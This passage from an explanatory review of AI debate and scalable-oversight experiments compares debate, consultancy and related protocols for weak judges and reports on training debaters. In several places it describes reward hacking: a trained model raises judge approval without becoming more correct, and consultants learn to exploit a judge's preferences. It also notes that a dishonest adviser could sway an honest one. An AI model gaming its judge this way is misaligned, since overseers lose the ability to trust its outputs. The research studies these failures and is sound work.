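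They also read 24 debates in which the strongest judge had picked the wrong answer. Half were on the logic task, and in 11 of those 12 the judge had made a logical error. Often the debater defending the right answer had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge failed to use this. Khan and colleagues found that such errors almost never explained people's wrong verdicts in the story debates.

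The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In six of them the question was ambiguous, and the wrong side won by choosing a reading that suited its answer.

The judges' training may partly explain these results. Companies mostly train and test models on answering questions directly, so judging a debate is less familiar to them, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that some training in judging would help. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding made no difference or lowered accuracy. The researchers guess that a weak judge's own reasoning displaced the better reasoning in the transcript. Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

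### When the model chooses its own answer

In those comparisons, the experimenters assigned the answers the models argued for. Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the model chooses its answer, and open debate, in which the model chooses its answer and a second copy has to argue for the other one.

They reused existing sessions. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly, then selected the consultancies in which the adviser happened to be defending Gemini's answer. In the debates, they treated the debater defending that answer as having chosen it.

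The model chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the written questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the questions with images. In open consultancy, judges accepted its answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they were much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

Because most choices were right, a small drop in the share of right answers the judge accepts can cancel out a large drop in the share of wrong ones. Suppose the adviser is right 84% of the time and the judge in a consultancy accepts 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong. The judge's accuracy is 0.84 × 90% + 0.16 × 10%, or about 77%. Now suppose that in a debate the judge accepts 82% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Accuracy is 0.84 × 82% + 0.16 × 50%, which is also about 77%.

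The acceptance rates in this example are invented, but the experiment showed a similar trade-off. When nothing was hidden, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in open debate and open consultancy, and weaker judges were more accurate in open consultancy. Open consultancy also led to higher accuracy than open debate when a text was hidden.

So which protocol is better depends on how the verdicts are used. Someone who just wants an answer has little reason to prefer open debate, but someone using the verdicts to train a model may care more about the judge accepting wrong answers than rejecting right ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that bad reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

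When the model chose a wrong answer in an open debate, its opponent also had a disadvantage, because it was a copy of the same model arguing for a correct answer that the model would not have given. Judges still rejected the wrong answer more often than in consultancy.

### A critic who is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tests proposer-critic debate. One copy of a model solves a problem, and another copy reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. Both then write two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The paper again compares debate with open consultancy, which has no critic.

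The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems, where automatic tests show whether a program works, and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The percentages in the table are the shares of problems each model solved alone.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
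|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. They had originally told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, which seems to have made it reject correct programs when there was no critic. They consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate.

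In the three pairs that gained, judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Accepted wrong answers fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all cases for the larger Qwen pair, from 18.3% to 8.3% for the Gemini pair, and from 27.7% to 18.5% for the Claude pair. The share of cases in which the judge rejected a correct answer changed by less than two percentage points in each pair. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, so the share of those wrong programs that its judge accepted fell from roughly three fifths to a third.

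One of the programming problems is to build a tree (a branching diagram of connected points) in which a certain total has a given value. With *n* points, the total cannot be less than 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program only rejected values below *n*. When the judge saw only the program, it ran through the sample inputs, found that they worked and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge then tried a case with three points, where the total is at least 5, and found that the program would accept an impossible value.

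### What the critic and the judge have to do

The researchers propose that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

All five debater models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this alone doesn't predict which pairs gain from debate. It is more useful to compare the critic with a judge who sees only the problem and the solution. The critic was clearly better than that judge in the three pairs that gained, and about equally good in the other two.

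To find out whether judges checked the critic's claims, the researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of transcripts and record whether the judge did any work of its own. The judges that gained from debate did so in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge did so in 61% to 67% without a critic and 25% to 53% with one. These percentages are uncertain because no person checked the ratings.

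In one transcript from the gpt-oss pair, a program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right answer was 1. The critic named this input, but the judge wrongly replied that the program handled 0 as a special case and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

It is less clear how much the checking contributed in the pairs that gained. With a critic present, the judges scored within three points of the critic itself, as one would expect if they simply followed it. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, reports that the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Problems the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which would explain some of the drop. But the researchers conclude that the judge is likely "just rubber stamping"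 the critic, despite instructions to verify the solution independently.

If so, an experimenter could use the critic's verdict directly and get about the same score. That would be fine only if the critic were trustworthy, and the judge is there because people may not be able to trust the stronger model.

Debate also helped less when the judge was stronger and could find more of the errors without a critic. When the researchers replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pair with the debaters' own model, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler instructions, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer significant. The macro-F1 score after a debate was about 0.84 with either judge and either set of instructions, but the stronger judge raised the score after a consultancy from 0.69 to as much as 0.82.

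Five pairs are too few to establish the two conditions, and the researchers call them a hypothesis. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show which one matters, or whether both are just signs of more capable models. The results for those two pairs count against gains larger than about three to five points but don't rule out a smaller benefit.

### Rebuttals added nothing

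The researchers then removed the speeches and showed the judge only the solution and the critic's initial assessment. In the three pairs that gained, the judge reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and the scores were statistically indistinguishable. For the larger Qwen pair, the short version cost about 2 cents per problem and the full debate about 6.

In the smaller Qwen pair, the speeches did change verdicts. The judge switched from rejecting a solution to accepting it in 104 cases and from accepting to rejecting in 28, but its score did not improve.

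This agrees with Kenton and colleagues' experiments and the story debates, where extra rounds did not help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* limits the conclusion to judging models that have already been trained. If researchers trained the models on the judge's verdicts, the prospect of a rebuttal might still discourage bad arguments.

On the programming problems, the critic's first assessment helped more than a second adviser did. Adding an adviser who wrote and defended a separate solution raised macro-F1 by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair, which could be chance, and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller one. The extra computation in a debate therefore doesn't explain its advantage on these problems.

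### Objections and the maths results

When the researchers discussed the work online, a commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that judges who give balanced verdicts score higher on macro-F1, even if they are guessing. Debate might therefore score higher than consultancy without making judges any better at spotting errors.

Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pair on code. They worked out what a judge would score in each protocol by guessing at random while accepting answers as often as the real judge did. The guessing judge would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a difference of about one point, whereas the real difference was 14 points. They also compared the protocols using Youden's *J*, the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, which is zero on average for any judge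 who guesses. On this measure, debate was still significantly better wherever they had reported a gain.

Measured by accuracy, debate beat consultancy by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on code, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Claude. These gains are smaller than those in macro-F1 but still substantial, so the replies mostly answer the objection.

The same commenter also objected that a protocol whose critic is free to agree isn't adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra help. He wanted scalable oversight tests in which the models compete. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description. They had let the critic choose its position to make the comparison with open consultancy as fair as possible, and they plan to train models in both cooperative and competitive versions. The objection still stands, because the experiments show that a second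 opinion can help a weaker judge but do not test a critic who is trying to win with a false objection.

Another commenter noted that the critic and the judge always came from the same model family, so they might understand each other unusually well or miss the same errors. Elasky and colleagues thought shared blind spots were more likely and said they would test pairs from different families.

The researchers originally left out mathematics. In trial debates, a solution could reach the right number through an unjustified step that the critic let pass, and the answer would still be labelled correct. They added competition maths problems in June 2026, still using the final answer as the label. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

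| Debaters and judge | Solution only | Open consultancy | Solution and critic's assessment | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairs as gains for debate, because both did significantly better than in consultancy. Together with the three pairs on maths, that makes five gains in eight combinations of task and models. But in maths, all three judges did worse in consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution, than when they saw the solution alone. A full debate improved on the solution alone only for the larger Qwen pair. It lowered the smaller Qwen pair's score by five points and made almost no difference to gpt-oss, so the apparent gain for gpt-oss came from consultancy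 lowering its score.

The gains on code and puzzles are more robust under this comparison. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's score rose from 0.66 with the solution alone to 0.83 after a full debate. It rose from 0.72 to 0.91 for Gemini and from 0.62 to 0.77 for Claude.

### Letting the models settle their disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, from July 2026, describes an even more cooperative protocol. Two different models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, meaning the premise, step or smaller question that causes the disagreement. Each model then updates its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this for up to five turns, stopping if they agree. The judge then reads the discussion and gives a verdict.

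Suppose two models give different answers for how far a ball travels, and their debate reveals that only one allowed for air resistance. A judge who couldn't do the whole calculation might still be able to tell whether the question says to ignore it.

The researchers tested the protocol on difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly in science, from three benchmarks. One pair of advisers was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were the much weaker GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. The researchers used only questions that exactly one adviser had initially answered correctly. In the debates, neither adviser could change its answer.

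| Source of the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two independent advisers | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser alone | 64.6% |

The reported 12.9% gain is the percentage-point difference between disagreement resolution and debate. This difference averages 4.3 points for GPT-4o and Claude and 21.3 points for GLM and Kimi.

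Debate was easy to beat here. One of the two advisers was always right, so a judge who picked one of their answers at random would have been right half the time, and debate did no better than that on average. Disagreement resolution gained only 5.1 points over two independent advisers who never replied to each other, and it was slightly less accurate than taking the stronger adviser's first answer would have been.

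However, an overseer may not know which adviser is stronger, so the researchers repeated the test on a subset in which each adviser was initially right about half the time. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations of benchmark, advisers and judge. Its average accuracy was about 59%, which is better than relying on either adviser, so the discussions moved the models towards correct answers more often than away from them.

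GPT-4o-mini contributed very little as the judge. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, so it rarely had an unresolved crux to check. When they agreed, it accepted their answer in all but two of 607 cases. Most of its wrong verdicts must therefore have come from cases in which the adviser with the correct answer had given it up. GPT-4, a stronger judge, did slightly better with debate than with disagreement resolution, perhaps because it could make better use of the conflicting arguments.

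The paper assumes that the advisers are generally honest and follow instructions, and it describes both protocols as similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. Disagreement resolution may be more vulnerable, because a dishonest adviser can persuade an honest one to change its answer, whereas in a debate the honest side has to keep arguing. If the honest adviser changes its answer, nobody is left to argue for the correct one, and this judge almost never questioned an agreement.

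## Can debate correct a judge who starts with the wrong belief?

Judges in the story debates mostly began with no opinion about the answer. A person judging a claim about vaccines or the climate usually already has an opinion, and may keep it whatever the debaters write. Two studies tested this by asking people for an answer before and after a debate. Accuracy rose by 7 points in one and 16 in the other, but many judges were still wrong afterwards, and AI judges often did not become more accurate.

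### Asking before and after

Suppose 60 of 100 judges are right before a debate and 69 are right after it. Nine judges may have switched from wrong to right and none the other way, or 18 may have switched from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong. A score taken only after the debate is 69% in both cases.

Asking each judge beforehand as well reveals both movements. Let *A* be the share of judges who start out right, *c* the share of wrong starters who switch to the right answer, and *l* the share of right starters who switch to the wrong one. Then:

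accuracy after the debate = *A*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *A*)*c*

If 18 of the 40 judges who start out wrong switch to the right answer, *c* is 45%. If nine of the 60 who start out right switch to the wrong answer, *l* is 15%. If 90% of the judges started out right and both rates stayed the same, accuracy would fall from 90% to 81%, because more judges would have a right answer to lose. At these rates, debate raises accuracy only in groups that start below 75%. The rates would probably differ between groups, but a gain among judges who are often wrong is still weak evidence that debate would help judges who are usually right.

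With an AI judge, experimenters can compare verdicts on the same question with and without a transcript. Human judges remember their first answer and may stick to it because they have already committed to it. Elasky and Nakasako made this comparison with an AI judge and found that one form of debate changed 21% of verdicts, while separate advisers changed only 4.6%.

### Claims about COVID-19 and climate change

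In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States as judges, half with mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. The judges assessed true-or-false claims from a set of 121, which experts had checked against journal articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, and had reference sources to cite. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds in which they could ask questions, and then answered again. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

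The last two columns of the table follow from the percentages and session counts in the paper.

| Judges and protocol | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 43% | 13% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 42% | 36% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 46% | 17% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 49% | 25% |

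Overall, judges were right after 70% of debates and 60% of consultancies. Judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer about as often in debates (45%) as in consultancies (46%). Debate did better overall because judges who started out right switched to the wrong answer only 15% of the time, compared with 31% in consultancies.

The 46% for consultancy is an average of very different cases. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth, while judges who started with the right answer switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the false one. An honest consultant therefore corrected wrong judges much more often than a debate did, but a judge has no way of knowing whether the consultant is honest. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement with the consultant often triggered resistance, yet judges changed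 their answer in about 60% of the sessions where the two disagreed. In a debate, the judge always hears a case for the answer they started with, which probably makes them less likely to abandon it, whether it is right or wrong.

Despite their label, sceptical judges were wrong at the start about as often as mainstream ones, because the claims were narrower than the beliefs that divided the groups. For example, someone who trusts masks in general could easily reject the study's claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The study is therefore better evidence about correcting particular mistakes than about changing someone's general view of the pandemic.

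Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate. The smaller gap could be due to chance (*p* = 0.2), and so could the difference between the groups (*p* = 0.13). Debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate, which accounts for about half of their 15.2-point gap.

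Confident judges were harder to correct. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, 62% of those with confidence below 40 out of 100 switched to the right answer after a debate, compared with 33% of those above 70. Consultancy corrected 42% of the confident group, which is not significantly different from the 33% for debate. Judges were also overconfident after both protocols. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.335 after consultancies and 0.231 after debates, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%.

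For the version published at NeurIPS, Rahman and colleagues also had people judge claims about climate change. They report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate change was presumably closer to 4.

The researchers also used GPT-4o as a judge. It was right after 69.8% of the COVID-19 debates, about as often as people. When the researchers gave it a persona with the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of a human judge, it was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. But the personas did not make it better at imitating those people. After debates, it agreed with the human verdict 66% of the time with a persona and 68% without one. It is unclear why personas raised accuracy, so it is hard to know whether they would do so on other subjects.

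### Statements about unfamiliar technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, describes a similar test on subjects few people know well. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules), and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a wrong general belief about the topic.

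Supersonic aircraft were another topic. Someone who thinks they never existed will probably also think that US policy in the 1970s was limited to exploratory research. The true statement in that pair is that the policy restricted an existing market.

Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with a limit of 100 words per turn. They had no hidden text to quote. Each person judged only one debate, whereas Rahman and colleagues' judges took part in several. The experiments produced 507 human judgements across five conditions. The table below shows the four in which judges answered the same question before and after. The *p*-values allow for the number of comparisons.

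| What the judge did | Right before | Right after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

The 16-point gain in the first row is less impressive than it looks. Of the 92 judges, 38 were right before the debate and 53 were right after it. A rough 95% interval for their final accuracy is 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The group also started unusually low, at 41%, so guessing again would have raised its accuracy to 50% on average. Final accuracy was about nine points higher with debate than with consultancy, with an interval from roughly −6 to 24 points.

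The other two groups, who had also read a debate before giving their second answer, strengthen the case for debate. Across all three groups, about 320 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. The interval for the final score is about 53% to 64%, which is above chance. A gain of around ten points is therefore a better estimate than 16, and people were still wrong about four times in ten.

The gain also depends on the mix of starting beliefs among the judges, which the researchers balanced and which may be different elsewhere. A group that knew more about these subjects would have had fewer wrong answers to correct. People's wrong answers about mirror life are probably closer to guesses than to convictions. Judges with low confidence before the debate improved by about four points more than the others, though this could be chance. No domain expert checked the statements, so some of the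 labels may be wrong.

In the fifth condition, the researchers tested whether a correction spreads by having judges read a debate about one statement and then answer a question about a different one on the same topic. For example, after the debate about US policy, a judge might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as for judges asked about the statement they had seen debated. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the interval around that accuracy runs from 49% to 67%, so it may not have.

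### AI judges on the same debates

AI judges mostly started with the right answer. The table shows results for judges whose prompts did not assign them any belief.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
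| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

These models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so they started with few errors for debate to correct and many right answers it could overturn. The changes for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 are both small and close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, one on each side. GPT-5.2 made about 11 more correct decisions out of nearly 200, which covered only 100 pairs of statements, each debated in two orders. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6% (*p* = 0.041). The clearest result is that Gemma, a very small model, fell to the level of guessing. Kenton and colleagues also found that their weakest judge did worse with debates than alone when no information was hidden from it.

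To create AI judges that started out wrong, the researchers put a false belief about the general topic into the prompt, while other copies received a true belief. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely changed, from 52.3% to 50.8%, but both groups moved further toward their assigned belief. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among copies with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with the false one. After consultancy, both groups moved away from their assigned belief. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one.

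Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most, with accuracy rising from 3.5% to 20.2% among copies given the false belief. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt told judges to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that keeps the false belief may simply be giving more weight to the first instruction.

### Voting and discussion

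The researchers also looked at whether groups of judges are better at correcting mistakes. They combined judges' answers into group votes, either counting every vote equally or weighting each by the judge's stated confidence. After a debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% with equal votes and from 45.8% to 65.3% with confidence-weighted votes (*p* = 0.028 for both).

Weighted voting had the highest final score of any human protocol, but it beat equal voting by only two groups out of 72. Weighted voting went from 33 correct decisions before the debate to 47 after it, and equal voting went from 31 to 45, so both gained 14. Both results come from a reanalysis of people in the earlier conditions. Actual discussion between people did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after they had talked it over.

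Discussion could lead AI judges to abandon correct beliefs. The researchers assembled panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. A majority of one judge held the true belief in half the panels and the false belief in the other half. Each panel read a debate and then discussed it. Judges in the minority often adopted the majority's belief, and they did so more often when their own belief was right than when it was wrong.

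| Panel | Right minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the three-copy panels, right judges were slightly more confident than wrong ones, so lower confidence does not explain why the right judges gave way. However, after the researchers controlled for confidence, the difference in how often the two groups gave way was not significant (*p* = 0.22). When these panels were required to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

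Panels that mixed different AI models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also gave these judges different personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models. Adding more judges made no clear difference in any of the AI panels.

The same-model panels are weak evidence against the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests they could challenge it. The evidence is weak because the judges held their discussion after the debate, their prompts had told them what to believe, and nobody was trying to win by lying.

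### When the judge already trusts the model

A judge may also get the wrong starting belief from an AI system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Confirmation Bias*, using a simpler protocol than debate. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language.

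For each question, participants first gave a probability for each possible answer. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that such answers were right most of the time, and gave their probabilities again. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave their probabilities a third time. Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

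GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants ended up right on 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them (*p* = 0.19), so they would have done about as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. Their research increased their average confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers, though their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants' written explanations suggest that many looked for something that contradicted GPT-4, found nothing and concluded it was right. That reasoning is sensible if the search would have uncovered an error, but these searches often wouldn't have. Experts who reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

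A debate would give such a person an opponent whose job is to find the contradiction. Recchia and colleagues tried a very limited version in a preliminary experiment with 192 people, who discussed questions with the older GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73%. The arguments may have helped slightly, but neither group did better than the model alone.

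Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On general-knowledge questions, participants were more often right after shorter conversations, and most often right when they had not talked to the model at all. Recchia's team suspects that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. If Recchia's team is right, people and the model could do better together than either did alone without the people having any skill at noticing the model's mistakes.

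Neither of the studies that found a benefit from debate tested it against this kind of trust. Both compared debate with consultants who were assigned the wrong answer half the time, so judges had little reason to trust them. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a leading model.

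## What happens when models are trained to win?

The experiments described so far mostly tested models as their developers had released them. Irving and colleagues wanted to train the debaters, rewarding each one when the judge picks its side. But this reward may make a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores higher by exploiting mistakes in the scoring instead of doing the task better. In one experiment, a Qwen3 model trained on school maths problems with a language model judging its answers. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

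### Judge accuracy and the model's own accuracy

Judge accuracy and the accuracy of the trained model's own answers can move in opposite directions.

Suppose a model solves 80% of problems correctly. A judge who accepts every answer is right 80% of the time but rewards correct and wrong answers equally, so training doesn't favor correct ones. A stricter judge who accepts 30% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones is right only 43% of the time (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 95%). But with this judge, a correct answer is six times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward, so the model can still learn to answer correctly.

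Researchers can measure both in proposer-critic debate, but only judge accuracy in the story debates, where the experimenter assigns the answers.

### Training on stories

In 2023, Anthropic trained versions of its Claude 2 model to argue about QuALITY passages that the judge could not see. In earlier attempts at longer debates, the models had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's. The debater whose answer the judge preferred received a reward that grew with the strength of the preference, and its opponent received an equal penalty.

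Training made the debaters more convincing, and best-of-N selection improved them further. Anthropic then trained the judge by giving it the correct answers to the practice questions. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions without any arguments, stayed at about 67%.

This improvement came from training the judge, since each figure averages over the whole range of debaters. When Anthropic kept the same judge and used stronger debaters, accuracy did not clearly change. The judge was much less reliable when one debater was stronger than the other, though training reduced this weakness.

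*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a benefit from training the debaters. The researchers first taught Llama 3 8B to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4, then had it debate copies of itself. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches, and the debate continued from both. The researchers scored each speech by the judge's confidence at the end of the debate, and training made the model more likely to write speeches like the higher-scoring one. They collected 7,512 pairs of speeches, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with the improved version.

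The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version trained only by imitation. The judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater (*p* < 10⁻⁶), although the researchers did not reward debaters for being correct or train the judge on their debates.

The same method made consultants more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate. The judge accepted the imitation-trained consultant's answer 36% of the time and the fully trained consultant's answer about half the time.

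After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. Consultants quoted less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, also judged the transcripts. It largely agreed with the original judge about which versions of the debater were most convincing (a correlation of 0.98), but much less about the consultants (0.51). This suggests that the consultants had learned to exploit the original judge's preferences.

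A four-point gain is small, and it comes from a task where quoting more of the hidden text is an obvious way to help the judge. When the judge can already see the whole problem, a debater has to improve in some other way.

### Imitating training by selection

In July 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, looked at problems that the judge could see in full. Its researchers did not train any models. They imitated the effect of training by generating many solutions and critiques, then selecting the ones that did best with the judge:

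1. A model writes 50 solutions to a problem.
2. For each solution, the model writes 50 critiques arguing that it is wrong.
3. A weaker judge reads each solution with each critique and gives a probability that the solution is correct.
4. The researchers calculate the score each solution would get if the critic drew *m* critiques at random and kept the most damaging one.
5. Using these scores, they calculate which solution the proposer would choose if it drew *n* solutions and kept the best, and how often that solution is actually correct.

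With *n* = 10, for example, the highest-scoring of the 50 solutions has an 18% chance of being chosen (1 − 0.98¹⁰), compared with 2% for a random pick. The researchers can raise *n* and *m* separately. Setting *m* to 1 gives an ordinary, unoptimised critic.

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as proposer and critic, and a Qwen model as judge. The 28 problems covered competitive programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check each step. The researchers picked problems that Sonnet usually got wrong.

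Without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge liked best raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. On the programming problems, it made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy, which is reward hacking. A critic reversed this effect and improved accuracy on the Lean proofs. A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean. Giving the proposer more room to think did not fully explain the gains on programming and puzzles, but it helped more than debate did on Lean.

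Choosing the most damaging critiques had almost no effect on the proposer's accuracy. In a follow-up comment, one researcher separated two ways extra critiques can help. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques makes the score less noisy, while selecting the most damaging critique puts more pressure on the proposer. Averaging helped a lot, but selection helped very little except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

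One programming problem shows why a critique that persuades the judge more may not be more accurate. A walker starts at the centre of a tree with *N* branches, each *M* points long, and moves at random. The program must calculate the average number of moves needed to visit every point. The proposed solution used a formula that matched the sample answer but was wrong in general. One critic tested it on two branches of length one, got 6, and noted that this matched the formula. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another critic tested the same case, said the answer was 4, and persuaded the judge that the program was certainly wrong.

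The correct answer is 5, because the walker reaches the first tip in one move and needs four more on average to reach the second. The second critic was right that the program fails on this case, but its own calculation was also wrong. Arcadia Alignment counts this critique as a successful counterexample, and a system that rewards verdicts would do the same.

The researchers do not rule out a benefit from optimising the critic. Optimisation helped on five of the ten programming problems, and the sample was too small to detect a modest average effect. A stronger critic may also be useful only after the proposer has learned to get past an ordinary one. Small samples were hard to avoid because the full procedure took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500 per problem.

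Selection can only pick from things the model already writes occasionally, whereas training can gradually produce behaviour that the original model would almost never show. Selection also works on one problem at a time, so it cannot show whether training would teach the model a trick that fools the judge on every problem.

### Training against a weaker judge

For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters. The training problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students.

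Kenton and colleagues used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge and left it unchanged throughout. It could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below this level but soon passed it, so the judge was then supervising a model that was better at the task. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results.

They compared three kinds of training:

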